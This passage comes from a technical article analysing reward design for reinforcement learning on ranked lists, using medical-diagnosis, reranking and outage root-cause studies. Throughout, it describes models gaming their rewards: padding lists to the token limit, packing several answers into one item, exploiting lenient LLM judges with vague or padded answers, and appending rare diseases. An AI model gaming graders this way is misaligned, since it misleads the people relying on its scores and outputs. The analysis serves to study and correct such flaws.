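| AlphaMed 7B | 57.3 | 44.2 | 5 | 55.2 | 43.9 | 5 |

The accuracy reward produced longer lists in five of the seven pairs. In two of those, the lists were much longer, and in the other three, both rewards produced lists of more than 700 items. Most of these huge lists evidently ran to the token limit.

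Before training, Qwen3 4B had an accuracy of 53.0% and an MRR of 40.5%, with about four items per list. Training with the accuracy reward raised its accuracy by almost 19 points but left its MRR practically unchanged. Taveekitworachai and colleagues describe the trained model as competitive with Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro because it found the right answer in 71.6% of cases, compared with 68.5% for Gemini. But Gemini had an MRR of 58.9% and averaged only 3.4 items per list, so its lists would be more useful to a doctor.

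The lists may have grown under the MRR reward because, on hard questions, GRPO can reinforce a very long list as strongly as an excellent short one, even though the reward discounts lower ranks. Suppose seven of eight rollouts miss the answer and the eighth has it in 200th place. The rewards are seven zeros and 0.005. The mean is 0.000625 and the standard deviation is 0.00165, which gives the long list an advantage of +2.65. If the eighth rollout had put the answer first, its advantage would also be +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in reward size.

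Repetition adds to the problem. Once the correct answer is in the list, nothing that follows can change either reward. But every later token still receives the rollout's advantage, so a list that never ends is reinforced as much as one that stops. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that the models repeated items at the end of the list and became less likely to produce the token that stops the output.

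They also suggest that earlier training on multiple-choice questions protects against this, since AlphaMed, which had been trained on such questions with reinforcement learning, kept its lists short. The evidence is thin. After training on the accuracy reward, AlphaMed's lists had about five items, but its answers averaged 3,419 tokens, compared with 218 after training on the MRR reward. Many of its answers had evidently run on too, in a way the item count missed. The m1 model had also learned from multiple-choice questions, by imitation instead of reinforcement, and its lists grew to more than 700 items.

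### Reordering a fixed set

A model can't pad its list when it only has to sort candidates it is given. *REARANK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for this task. A keyword search first finds 100 passages for a query. The model then reads 20 of them at a time, reasons about them and puts them in order. It starts at the bottom of the results and moves up in overlapping groups, so good passages can rise to the top.

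The ranking part of the reward uses nDCG@10, which is nDCG computed on the first ten passages, with human relevance grades from 0 to 3. The reward measures how much of the possible improvement the model achieved:

$$r_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\text{nDCG}_{\text{new}} - \text{nDCG}_{\text{start}}}{\text{nDCG}_{\text{best}} - \text{nDCG}_{\text{start}}}$$

Here "start" is the order in which the model received the passages, and "best" is the highest score any order of those passages could reach. If the starting order scores 0.50 and the best order 0.90, a new order scoring 0.70 earns 0.5. Leaving the passages as they were earns 0, and an order scoring 0.40 earns −0.25. The total reward is $0.8\, r_{\text{rank}}$ plus 0.1 for each of two format checks.

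Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced this scaling because some sets of passages allow higher scores than others, and because they wanted to reduce the variance of the reward. Under standard GRPO, however, it has no effect on the ranking signal. All rollouts in a group start from the same passages in the same order, so the starting and best scores are constants, which cancel out of the advantages. Four new orders for the passages above illustrate this:

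| nDCG@10 of the new order | Scaled reward | Advantage from nDCG | Advantage from scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | +1.26 | +1.26 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| 0.40 | −0.25 | −1.26 | −1.26 |

The scaling matters when rollouts in the same group differ in format. If the starting order scores 0.85 and the best 0.90, an improvement of 0.01 in nDCG adds 0.16 to the total reward, more than either format check. Without the scaling it would add 0.008, and the format checks would outweigh it. The scaling would also matter if advantages were computed by comparing rewards across queries. The paper mentions normalising both within the group and relative to "the batch", but its formulas fit the group version.

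The training data came from only 179 queries. For each query, Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew 50 random sets of 20 passages, then removed sets that had no relevant passage or whose starting order scored below 0.1. They report about 12,000 training examples, although 179 times 50 is 8,950 even before removals. The table shows nDCG@10 on two web-search test sets and the average over seven collections from other fields. Other researchers trained Rank-R1, a rival model, from the same Qwen model, also with reinforcement learning.

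| Model | Web search 2019 | Web search 2020 | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 68.3 | 62.7 | 50.1 |
| Rank-R1 7B | 72.7 | 68.5 | 53.3 |
| REARANK 7B | 74.2 | 70.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 55.8 |

Training on the ranking metric clearly helped, although the score fell on one of the seven other collections, from 37.4 to 35.2. The comparison with Rank-R1 is more informative about the choice of reward. Rank-R1 received a reward of 1 for naming the most relevant passage and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues criticise this signal as sparse, but Rank-R1 came within 1.5 points of their model on all three measures. However, Rank-R1 needed 72,000 training queries, and it picks out one passage at a time instead of sorting a whole set, so the remaining gap can't be credited to the reward alone.

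### What depends on the metric

Rewarding position seems to improve the order of a list somewhat. In four of the seven medical pairs, the MRR reward led to a judged MRR 3 to 5 points higher than the accuracy reward did, and the other three pairs were practically tied. The two runs with the same reward differed by about as much, so any single pair is weak evidence, but the accuracy reward never had a clear lead.

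The metric also doesn't penalize padding, but whether a model pads its lists depends heavily on its starting point. With the same MRR reward, average list lengths ranged from 5 to 814 items. With the accuracy reward, changing the prompt for Qwen2.5 7B was enough to increase list length from 6 items to 615. REARANK avoided the problem because its task fixes the set of passages. A team that used nDCG to reward freely written lists would not have that protection.

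ThinkFL's failure probably had little to do with reciprocal rank, which trained a Qwen model of similar size without trouble. The more likely causes are the long chains of tool calls, the update settings, and the initial fine-tuning, which may have left too little variety between rollouts. To find out, Zhang and colleagues would have to repeat the failed run several times with the linear score and no other changes, and count the tied groups under each formula.

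## Deciding whether an item matches the ground truth

A grader must identify which item in a list, if any, matches the correct answer before it can compute that answer's rank. This is easy when the candidates have fixed identifiers, like the passages that REARANK sorts, but harder when the model writes free text, because a disease can have several names and an answer can be more or less specific than the ground truth.

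The matching rule can change a score severalfold. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a judge found the correct answer in 68.5% of the model's lists, while exact matching found it in 18.4%. The rule can also change which model scores higher. Qwen2.5 14B scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 mini under exact matching, 13.1% to 12.8%. GPT-4.1 mini led 61.7% to 52.8% when the judge graded the answers, but the judge was GPT-4.1 mini itself.

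### Five matching rules

OpenAI's *Graders*, a reference page for developers, describes ready-made versions of most of the common rules. Each rule can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The table gives the model's answer first, then the ground truth.

| Rule | Accepts an item if | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | the two texts are identical | "MS" (multiple sclerosis) for "MS" (mitral stenosis) | "gallstone ileus" for "gall stone ileus" |
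| Normalisation | they are identical without capitals and punctuation | "Rh+" for "Rh−" | "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" |
| Fuzzy similarity | their similarity is at least, say, 0.8 | "hypothyroidism" for "hyperthyroidism" (0.90) | "kidney stone" for "nephrolithiasis" (0.22) |
| Partial match | the item contains the ground truth | "pseudogout" for "gout" | "pancreatitis, acute" for "acute pancreatitis" |
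| Judge | a language model considers them equivalent | "infection" for "bacterial meningitis", if the judge is lenient | "hand, foot and mouth disease", if the judge takes it for several answers |

The first four rules compare letters and words, so they can't match synonyms without a list of them. OpenAI warns that exact matching gives no credit for "1" when the reference is "1.0", or for an abbreviated state name.

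Fuzzy similarity can also accept wrong answers, because medical terms with opposite meanings often differ by only a few letters. The scores in the table use the *token set ratio*, which ignores word order and gives full marks to any answer containing all the words of the ground truth. Some graders use the similarity directly as the reward, without a threshold, so a wrong answer gets partial credit for similar spelling.

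### One list under four rules

Suppose the correct diagnosis is "myocardial infarction" and the model writes this list:

1. cardiac event
2. pulmonary embolism or myocardial infarction
3. heart attack

The first item is a broader category, the second combines two diagnoses, and the third is a synonym. The rank depends on which of these the grader accepts.

| Rule | First accepted item | Rank | Reciprocal rank |
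|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching, with or without normalisation | none | none | 0 |
| Partial match or token set ratio | pulmonary embolism or myocardial infarction | 2 | 0.50 |
| Lenient judge | cardiac event | 1 | 1.00 |
| Strict judge | heart attack | 3 | 0.33 |

The strict judge gives the fairest result here, since the first item is too general and the second names two diagnoses. Splitting the second item into two candidates is also fair. "Myocardial infarction" then comes third, after "cardiac event" and "pulmonary embolism", and the reward is again 0.33.

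The rule also determines what training reinforces. Take four lists that differ only in their first item and have no correct answer below it. With a reward of 1 for a match in first place, GRPO gives these advantages:

| First item | Exact | Partial match | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| myocardial infarction | +1.73 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| heart attack | −0.58 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| cardiac event | −0.58 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
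| pulmonary embolism or myocardial infarction | −0.58 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Partial matching reinforces the hedged answer as strongly as the right one and discourages the synonym. The lenient judge accepts all four answers, so the group provides no training signal.

If the grader accepts partial matches, a model can raise its score a lot by joining several answers into one item. In the five-component outage, putting "A or B" first and C, D and E after it raises the expected reciprocal rank from 0.685 to 0.82, and a single item naming all five components raises it to 1.00. The engineer learns less from these lists, because they no longer show the order of the joined components.

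### Packing several answers into one

Taveekitworachai and colleagues observed this behaviour in a model they trained to give a single answer instead of a list. The reward was 1 if the answer contained the text of the ground truth. The model learned to write several answers in the space for one, which raised its training reward. But its accuracy fell from about 43% before training to 25.2%, as graded by the judge, which was instructed to reject such answers.

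They also asked this model for ranked lists, and its judged accuracy was 3.6%. They attribute this to items that contained several answers, but their length figures suggest that the low accuracy came mostly from the model failing to write a list at all. The lists averaged 3.01 items when empty lists are excluded and 0.29 when they are included, so only about one output in ten had a usable list. Over a third of those usable lists contained the correct answer, close to the untrained model's 40%.

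The models trained on ranked lists with the accuracy and MRR rewards were graded with the same partial-match rule. They evidently packed much less into each item, since the strict judge still accepted an answer in 57% to 62% of their lists. This may be because a list already lets a model give a second guess as a separate item.

### Instructions for a judge

A judge can recognise synonyms, but it needs instructions on what not to accept as a match. The full instructions that Taveekitworachai and colleagues gave their judge contain 14 rules. Under these rules, an item must contain exactly one answer, so the judge should reject alternatives joined by "or", commas or symbols such as a slash. It should also reject items that repeat a diagnosis in several forms, and broad terms such as "cardiac event" unless the ground truth is exactly that term.

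Their shorter version of the instructions listed the kinds of equivalence to accept, such as synonyms and minor misspellings, but gave no grounds for rejecting an item. In the Judge-MRR experiments, a model trained with this version learned to write vague and grouped answers. That comparison used the full instructions as the standard, so it measures how much the model exploited the shorter version's leniency, not how often the full instructions agree with doctors.

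Strict instructions can also cause errors. Under one rule, the judge must return the first valid rank when several items are slight variations of the same answer. Under another, repeating the same concept in several items is invalid. A list with "heart attack" first and "myocardial infarction" second could therefore earn 1 or 0, depending on which rule the judge follows. The judge must also reject lists whose lower items seem designed to make the first look better, so it has to guess the motive and could penalise an honest list whose later candidates are weak.

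### OpenAI's attempts to train against a judge

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes three attempts to build a grader for medical questions. Each answer was one short phrase rather than a list, but the matching problem is the same. OpenAI trained its small reasoning model o4-mini on 100 cases and tested it on another 100.

The first grader added 0.85 times the token set ratio to 0.15 times an exact match. Its scores show how loosely spelling follows meaning:

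| Model's answer | Ground truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| enveloped double stranded linear dna virus | double-stranded, enveloped dna virus | 0.85 |
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | 0.82 |
| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | 0.48 |
| acute rheumatic fever | postinfectious glomerulonephritis | 0.22 |
| amygdala | hippocampus | 0.18 |

The reward stayed flat during training. OpenAI concluded that the signal was not rich enough and replaced the formula with GPT-4.1 as a judge. The judge's instructions were to award 0.15 for an exact match, 0.35 for a clinical synonym, 0.35 for the same family of diseases and 0.15 for a shared term, and to deduct 0.10 for an unrelated answer.

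The model soon learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans, which raised its scores, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points. When the ground truth was "aspirin", for example, it specified a chewable 325 mg dose and added nitroglycerin. The prompt required exactly one phrase, but the judge's scoring rules had no deduction for extra content. The point values may also have encouraged padding. An exact match alone was worth only 0.15, so a correct answer needed points from other criteria too, and adding a synonym gave the judge an obvious basis for awarding them.

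The third grader, also based on GPT-4.1, assigned each answer to one of six levels, from the same concept (1.00) through the wrong subtype of a disease (0.45) to unrelated (0). This clinical score made up 90% of the total, and spelling similarity made up 10%. The grader could deduct 0.05 if the answer lacked an important adjective such as "acute". One worked example in its instructions omits this deduction, giving "pancreatitis" 0.843 for "acute pancreatitis" instead of 0.793. The instructions have no explicit rule against naming several things, although OpenAI describes them as stricter about the output.

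Training with this grader raised the average score over three test runs from 0.667 to 0.719, while the larger model o3 scored 0.678. This is weak evidence of a medical improvement, because the same grader also measured the result. OpenAI had checked the grader's judgements with o3 instead of clinicians, although it calls review by domain experts essential.

The guide's error analysis adds to the doubt because its criticism seems to apply to the old grader, not the new one. OpenAI says the scoring was harsh on close answers, such as "carotid duplex ultrasound" for "carotid doppler", which scored 0.5525. The old string formula gives exactly that score (0.85 × 0.65), while the new grader was supposed to round to three decimals.

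The guide's chart of test scores appears to have the same problem. OpenAI reads it as evidence of better medical reasoning, but the chart's averages don't match the new grader's. In the chart, 39 of the trained model's answers fall in the top two of ten score bands, compared with 46 of the untrained model's. If these are string scores, they don't support the claimed improvement, but they also can't show whether the answers became medically worse or only wordier.

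### Wrong labels and several valid answers

A perfect matching rule still gives the wrong reward if the ground truth is wrong. Suppose A caused an outage but the records list C as the cause. Lists that rank C above A then get a higher reward, and GRPO reinforces them. Random labeling errors mostly add noise, but the model learns to repeat consistent ones.

OpenAI accepted the labels in its medical dataset without checking them. It later noticed that o3 and the trained o4-mini sometimes scored zero on the same cases, and it recommended that an expert relabel those cases. A shared zero is a good reason to check a label but not to change it automatically. The case may be hard, and two models from the same company may well make the same mistake.

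A label can also be correct but incomplete. A multiple-choice question needs only one right answer among its options, but other answers may also be right once the options are removed. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues converted exam questions to open-ended ones, they prompted GPT-4.1 mini to keep only those with an unambiguous answer, and it dropped 27% of the training questions.

They then tested how often grading against a single label rejects a list that contains another valid answer. They compared lists from the model trained with Judge-MRR with a version of the exam dataset MedQA in which experts had recorded all valid answers. Of 1,149 lists, 233 contained the original answer. Another 43 had been marked wrong but contained a different valid answer, and counting these as correct raises accuracy from 20.3% to 24.0%. The comparison used exact matching after normalisation, so it would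 still have missed many synonyms.

Of the 233 lists that contained the original answer, 133 contained every valid answer, but this figure is flattering because 78 of them had only one valid answer to find. In the 155 cases with several valid answers, the model listed them all in 55.

Grading against a single label also affects how the model learns to order its diagnoses. If the model puts another valid diagnosis first and the exam's answer second, reciprocal rank gives it 0.5. Training then teaches the model to predict which valid answer the exam's author chose. Accepting any valid answer removes this incentive, but experts must then record the alternatives for every training case.

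### Services, pods and machines

In software, two answers can refer to the same fault at different levels of detail. Zhang and colleagues assign each root cause to exactly one of three levels: the service, the pod (one running copy of a service) or the node (the machine). In one of their examples, the pod checkoutservice-0 is overloaded. The whole checkout service and the machine may show symptoms, but only the pod is the root cause.

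Suppose the true cause is the pod checkoutservice-0, and a model lists CheckoutService first, checkoutservice-0 second and node-0 third. If the grader accepts only the pod, the reciprocal rank is 0.5. If it also accepts the service that the pod belongs to, the reciprocal rank is 1. A grader that accepts partial name matches would wrongly count every pod of a service as correct when the service is the true cause, because a name like checkoutservice-0 contains the service's name. Numbered names can also match wrongly, since "node-10" contains "node-1".

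Accepting the right service as a match encourages vague answers. Zhang and colleagues' main test system had 7 services and 44 pods, so the right service is much easier to guess than the right pod. If three pods of the right service are equally likely to be at fault, listing all three has an expected reciprocal rank of (1 + 0.5 + 0.33)/3 = 0.61. Naming only the service would earn 1 under the lenient rule and 0 under the strict one. A developer could give partial credit for the right service, because knowing it helps the engineer. But if that credit is above 0.61, the model earns more here by naming only the service.

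Zhang and colleagues start their formulas from the rank and don't say how the grader handles these cases. The required output format has fields for each suspect's node, service and pod. If a match in any field were enough, one item could contain three different guesses.

### Labels influenced by the model's predictions

The ground truth can also depend on the model's output. In the workflow that Zhang and colleagues propose, engineers who reject ThinkFL's answer still use its list and path to look for the true cause, and their conclusion becomes the ground truth for grading that same output. A wrong but persuasive list could therefore lead the engineers to the wrong cause and receive a high reward.

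Suppose engineers accept the first suggestion unchecked in 20% of outages and find the true cause in the rest. In the five-component example, a list with A first would then appear correct in 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60% of outages, although A is the cause in only 50%. If a list with B first came with an explanation so convincing that engineers accepted it unchecked in 60% of outages, it would appear correct in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 68%, although B is the cause in only 20%. The less accurate list would appear correct more often, so training on these labels would teach later versions of the model to rank B first.

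Zhang and colleagues did not measure this effect. Their main experiments used the existing labels of a public dataset, and for a second system they injected the faults themselves, so ThinkFL's lists could not have influenced the labels in either case. In a small informal study, they showed some reasoning paths to developers and engineers, who said the paths helped them understand the diagnosis and resolve problems faster. This doesn't show whether a convincing wrong path would mislead them.

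Taveekitworachai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians saw an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia. With or without an explanation, the clinicians became more likely to adopt the diagnosis, even when it contradicted their first impression.

Blind labelling would remove this influence. The person who determines the cause works from the original measurements and records a conclusion before seeing the model's list or path. This takes longer and withholds help that the engineer may need during an outage. A team could instead let one engineer use the list to repair the system and ask a second to label the case later without seeing it.

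Blinding a random sample of outages would also show how large the problem is. If the label agrees with the model's first suggestion in 60% of ordinary cases but only 50% of blind ones, the difference is an estimate of the model's influence on the label. A team would need about 200 cases of each kind for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors. Blind labels can still be wrong, because the same misleading measurement can lead both the engineer and the model to the wrong cause. Injected faults avoid that problem, since the team knows the cause in advance, but they may be simpler than real failures.

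## List length, duplicates and stated confidence

Even with a perfect matching rule, a model can raise its score by naming more candidates. As in the medical experiment, reciprocal rank does not penalize an extra distinct candidate at the end of the list, however unlikely it is.

### What an extra candidate earns

Adding a candidate at the end of the list, at rank $k$, raises the expected score by its probability $p$ of being correct times the difference between the score for rank $k$ and the score for a missing answer. The table gives these gains for the five-component outage, where A to E have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The linear column uses the recall formula from ThinkFL, with 0.1 for a missing answer.

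| Added to the list | Hit anywhere | Reciprocal rank | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, in second place | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| C, in third place | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| D, in fourth place | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| E, in fifth place | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.025 |

All the gains are positive, so the best policy under any of these scores is to list everything. A developer who wants shorter lists has to build that into the task or the reward.

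The simplest way to prevent padding is to require a fixed number of candidates, but then the model can't give a shorter list when the evidence is clear. If three were required, it would have to name two other suspects even if the measurements left no doubt about A.

A model that gains from every extra item tends to fill its list to the cap. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose pathology cases. They prompted it to list at most ten candidate diagnoses and drop very unlikely ones. With a reward of 1 for a list that contained the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, the lists averaged 9.56 items.

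A penalty for each extra item lets the list length vary with the evidence. If the penalty is 0.08 for each item after the first, the best list is A and B under reciprocal rank, A, B and C under the linear score, and everything except E under the hit-anywhere score. Reciprocal rank gives the shortest list because it already discounts lower places steeply. The right penalty therefore depends on the position score used with it.

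Standard GRPO distorts this calculation. Suppose all four rollouts miss the correct answer, with lists of 1, 2, 3 and 5 items. With a penalty of 0.08 per extra item, the rewards are 0, −0.08, −0.16 and −0.32, and the advantages are +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. A penalty of 0.001 would give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. When every rollout fails, even a tiny penalty therefore pushes the model firmly towards shorter lists, although a longer list might help most in these hard cases. This could be why the small Llama model in the gene project came to answer with a single gene. Variants that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, preserve the scale, so a small penalty has only a small effect.

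### A reward that shrinks as the list grows

Hua and colleagues replaced the hit-anywhere reward with one that depends on both rank and length. For a list of $n$ diagnoses with the correct one at rank $i$, it is

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it is 0 if the correct diagnosis is missing. The rewards for the $n$ places always add up to 1, so a longer list divides the same total among more places. The parameter $\tau$ controls how evenly it does so. When $\tau$ is small, first place gets nearly everything.

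Hua and colleagues prove that a correct diagnosis earns more when it is placed higher in a list of the same length, and more when it holds the same place in a shorter list. Both results assume that the correct diagnosis is in the list, but the model has to decide whether to include a candidate before knowing whether it is correct. The model's expected $R_d$ is an average of the listed candidates' probabilities, weighted by place, so it can't exceed the highest of those probabilities. A list with only the most likely diagnosis therefore has the highest expected $R_d$ whatever the value of $\tau$, though other lists can tie with it.

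| Items listed | Reward if the first is correct, τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 | Expected reward in the outage, τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.777 | 0.661 | 0.433 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.563 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.505 | 0.409 | 0.333 |

The trained models still listed seven to nine diagnoses on average. One likely reason is that the reward hardly changes at that length, so training does little to shorten lists that start out long. With $\tau = 0.8$ and the correct diagnosis first, cutting a list from ten items to five raises the reward by only 0.001, while cutting it from two to one raises it by 0.22.

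The rest of the reward may also have protected longer lists. The full formula is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_d + R_e - 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}_c & \text{if the format is correct} \\ -0.5\, n_f & \text{if there are } n_f \text{ format errors} \end{cases}$$

where $R_e$ includes a bonus of 0.1 for proposing medical tests that can distinguish between the listed diagnoses. A list of one leaves the tests nothing to distinguish, so it may forfeit the bonus. In the outage example with $\tau = 0.8$, that would make every longer list in the table better than the list of one.

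The term $\mathbf{1}_c$ is 1 when the judge finds a forbidden kind of entry, and $R_d$ is then set to 0. Hua and colleagues added it because their models appended rare diseases to every case to earn rewards, and because the judge accepted vague diagnoses. An entry is forbidden if it contradicts the true diagnosis, names a disease that doesn't exist, or fits most of a reference list of similar but wrong diagnoses. Only 384 of the 959 training cases (about 40%) had such a list, so the check for vagueness can't have worked fully in the rest. A rare disease also passes if it doesn't contradict the true diagnosis.

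The published examples still contain some padding. For a liver cancer that had spread to the floor of the mouth, four of the nine entries in the final list were metastatic versions of four others. For a case of Kaposi sarcoma, the model's first set of ten candidate diagnoses included "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign and do not spread.

Hua and colleagues compared four versions of the reward on 386 test cases, with three other language models as judges. The model first listed possible diagnoses, then received test results and gave a final diagnosis. Each stage could have its own $\tau$.

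| Reward | Correct diagnosis in first list | Final diagnosis correct | Items in first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit anywhere | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 in both stages | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 in both stages | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

The version with a changing $\tau$ produced lists about two items shorter than the hit-anywhere reward did, without losing accuracy. Hua and colleagues write that it beat every fixed setting, but keeping $\tau$ at 0.8 found slightly more correct diagnoses in the first stage. Their 95% interval for the changing version is 61.1% to 67.0%, which includes every first-stage result except the 57.2%. The gain in final diagnoses is larger, though the interval reflects only the choice of test cases, not the variation between training runs. They also describe the hit-anywhere reward as the limit of the formula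 for very small $\tau$, but that limit is actually hit@1, which would give no credit for a correct diagnosis below first place.

### When the full list is required

A length reward can also point the other way. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MM-R5*, trained a model to reorder document pages, which it reads as images, by their relevance to a question. The output should contain every candidate page, so a short list is an error. If $s_j$ is 1 when the page at rank $j$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and there are $m$ relevant pages, the ranking reward is

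$$R_{\text{result}} = \frac{\sum_j s_j / j^3}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} 1/j^3}$$

Xu and colleagues cube the reciprocal rank to emphasise the top of the list more than nDCG does. With a single relevant page, first place earns 1, second place 0.125 and third place 0.037. Cubing can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose three rollouts rank the answer first, second and fifth, and a fourth omits it. The list with the answer second has an advantage of +0.20 under reciprocal rank but −0.38 under the cubed version, so training with the cubed version would make that list less likely.

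The format reward multiplies three terms. One is 1 if the required tags are in place and 0 otherwise. The others are

$$R_{\text{len}} = 1 - \frac{|\ell - n|}{n}, \qquad R_{\text{range}} = \frac{v}{\ell}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $\ell$ is the length of the list after merging duplicates, and $v$ is the number of entries that refer to real pages. The range term is meant to penalise invented page numbers. But for lists of up to $n$ entries, $R_{\text{len}}$ is $\ell/n$, so the product is $v/n$ and the list length cancels out. With ten candidates, a list of eight real pages earns 0.8, and so does the same list with two invented pages at the end. Invented entries lower the format reward only once the list is longer than $n$.

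Merging duplicates likewise means that repeats are not penalized. This matters little when a program reads the list, because the program can discard repeats and invalid numbers. In a list of freely written diagnoses, however, a term like $R_{\text{len}}$ would reward the model for padding the list.

Xu and colleagues tested the training stages but not the individual reward terms, so we can't tell from their results whether the cube or the length term helped. On questions about 313 long documents, the untrained model found relevant pages with a Recall@1 of 64.8% when prompted to reason. Imitation training alone raised this to 66.7%, reinforcement learning alone to 65.9%, and both together to 69.5%.

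### ThinkFL's penalty for unsupported and repeated suspects

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their small models sometimes named components that appeared nowhere in their reasoning path, or listed the same component several times. Their grader subtracts a weighted penalty for this:

$$H = \lambda_1 \frac{N_{\text{inv}}}{N_{\text{total}}} + \lambda_2 \frac{N_{\text{dup}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

$N_{\text{inv}}$ is the number of listed suspects missing from the path, $N_{\text{dup}}$ is the number of duplicates, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the length of the list. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the severity of each part.

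Because the formula divides by the length of the list, a model can reduce the penalty by adding suspects. A list of two with one unsupported suspect has a penalty of $\lambda_1/2$. Adding eight suspects that appear in the path reduces it to $\lambda_1/10$, although the unsupported suspect is still there. A longer list reduces the penalty for duplicates in the same way.

This strengthens the existing incentive to pad. Suppose the outage list is "A, B", B is missing from the path, and a wholly unsupported list would receive a weighted penalty of 0.2. The penalty is then 0.10. Adding C, D and E, which are in the path, lowers the penalty to 0.04 and raises the expected linear score by 0.19. The total gain is 0.25, and almost a quarter of it comes from reducing a penalty meant to discourage unsupported entries.

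"Supported" is also a weak requirement, because a suspect only needs to appear in the path, and a single call to the trace tool can return several services, including healthy ones. A model could list them all without increasing the penalty. But a model that correctly infers a faulty machine from the behaviour of its pods could be penalised if the machine's name never appeared in the path.

Subtracting a fixed amount for each unsupported or repeated suspect would stop the dilution. If the amount is 0.1, one unsupported suspect lowers the score by 0.1 whether the list has two suspects or ten. The penalty for repeats would still miss duplicates that are worded differently, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", unless the matching rule recognises them.

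### Why order doesn't reveal probability

A perfectly sorted list without padding still doesn't show how likely each candidate is. The order "A, B, C, D, E" is right for the outage example, where A has a probability of 0.50. It would be equally right if A had 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, or if A had 0.24 and the others 0.19 each. An engineer might restart A immediately at 0.96 but collect more measurements at 0.24. Position scores can't teach the model to distinguish these cases, since the same order is best in all three. With a penalty per item, the length of the list gives a little rough information about the probabilities.

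The model could instead state a probability for each candidate, and the grader could score it. Let $q$ be the stated confidence in an answer, and let $a$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The *Brier score* is the squared error $(q-a)^2$, so lower is better. If the answer's true probability of being correct is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the expected error is smallest when $q = p$. This makes the scoring rule *proper*, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

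Many plausible rules are not proper. Under the absolute error $|q-a|$, a model that correctly gives B a confidence of 0.20 has an expected error of 0.32. It could reduce that to 0.20 by claiming a confidence of 0. Training on this rule would push confidences towards 0 and 1.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

The Brier score alone is a poor reward when the model also chooses the answer. An absurd answer with a confidence of 0 has a perfect score, while A with the correct confidence of 0.50 has an expected error of 0.25. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a reward for correctness. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its formula is

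$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = a - (q-a)^2$$

The expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For any given answer, it is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. This maximum is largest for the most probable answer. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. The rewards in the outage example are as follows.

| Answer and confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
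| A, 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| B, 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Absurd answer, 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can't replace the Brier score because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. With the logarithmic score, A with a confidence of 0.50 would have an expected reward of −0.19, which is lower than the absurd answer's.

The balance between the two terms also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a version that weights correctness by $\alpha$ and calibration by $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, absurd answers can again earn the highest reward. With $\alpha = 0.2$, A with the right confidence has an expected reward of 0.70, while an answer that is certainly wrong earns 0.80 at a confidence of 0. A developer who uses this version to emphasise calibration should keep $\alpha$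 at 0.5 or above.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects the RLCR reward to a user's decision to accept or reject an answer. Suppose the user accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$. An accepted answer scores $1-t$ if it is correct and $-t$ if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. The paper shows that adding up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore suits a model whose users differ in how sure they need to be.

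Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require information from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten groups by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
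|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
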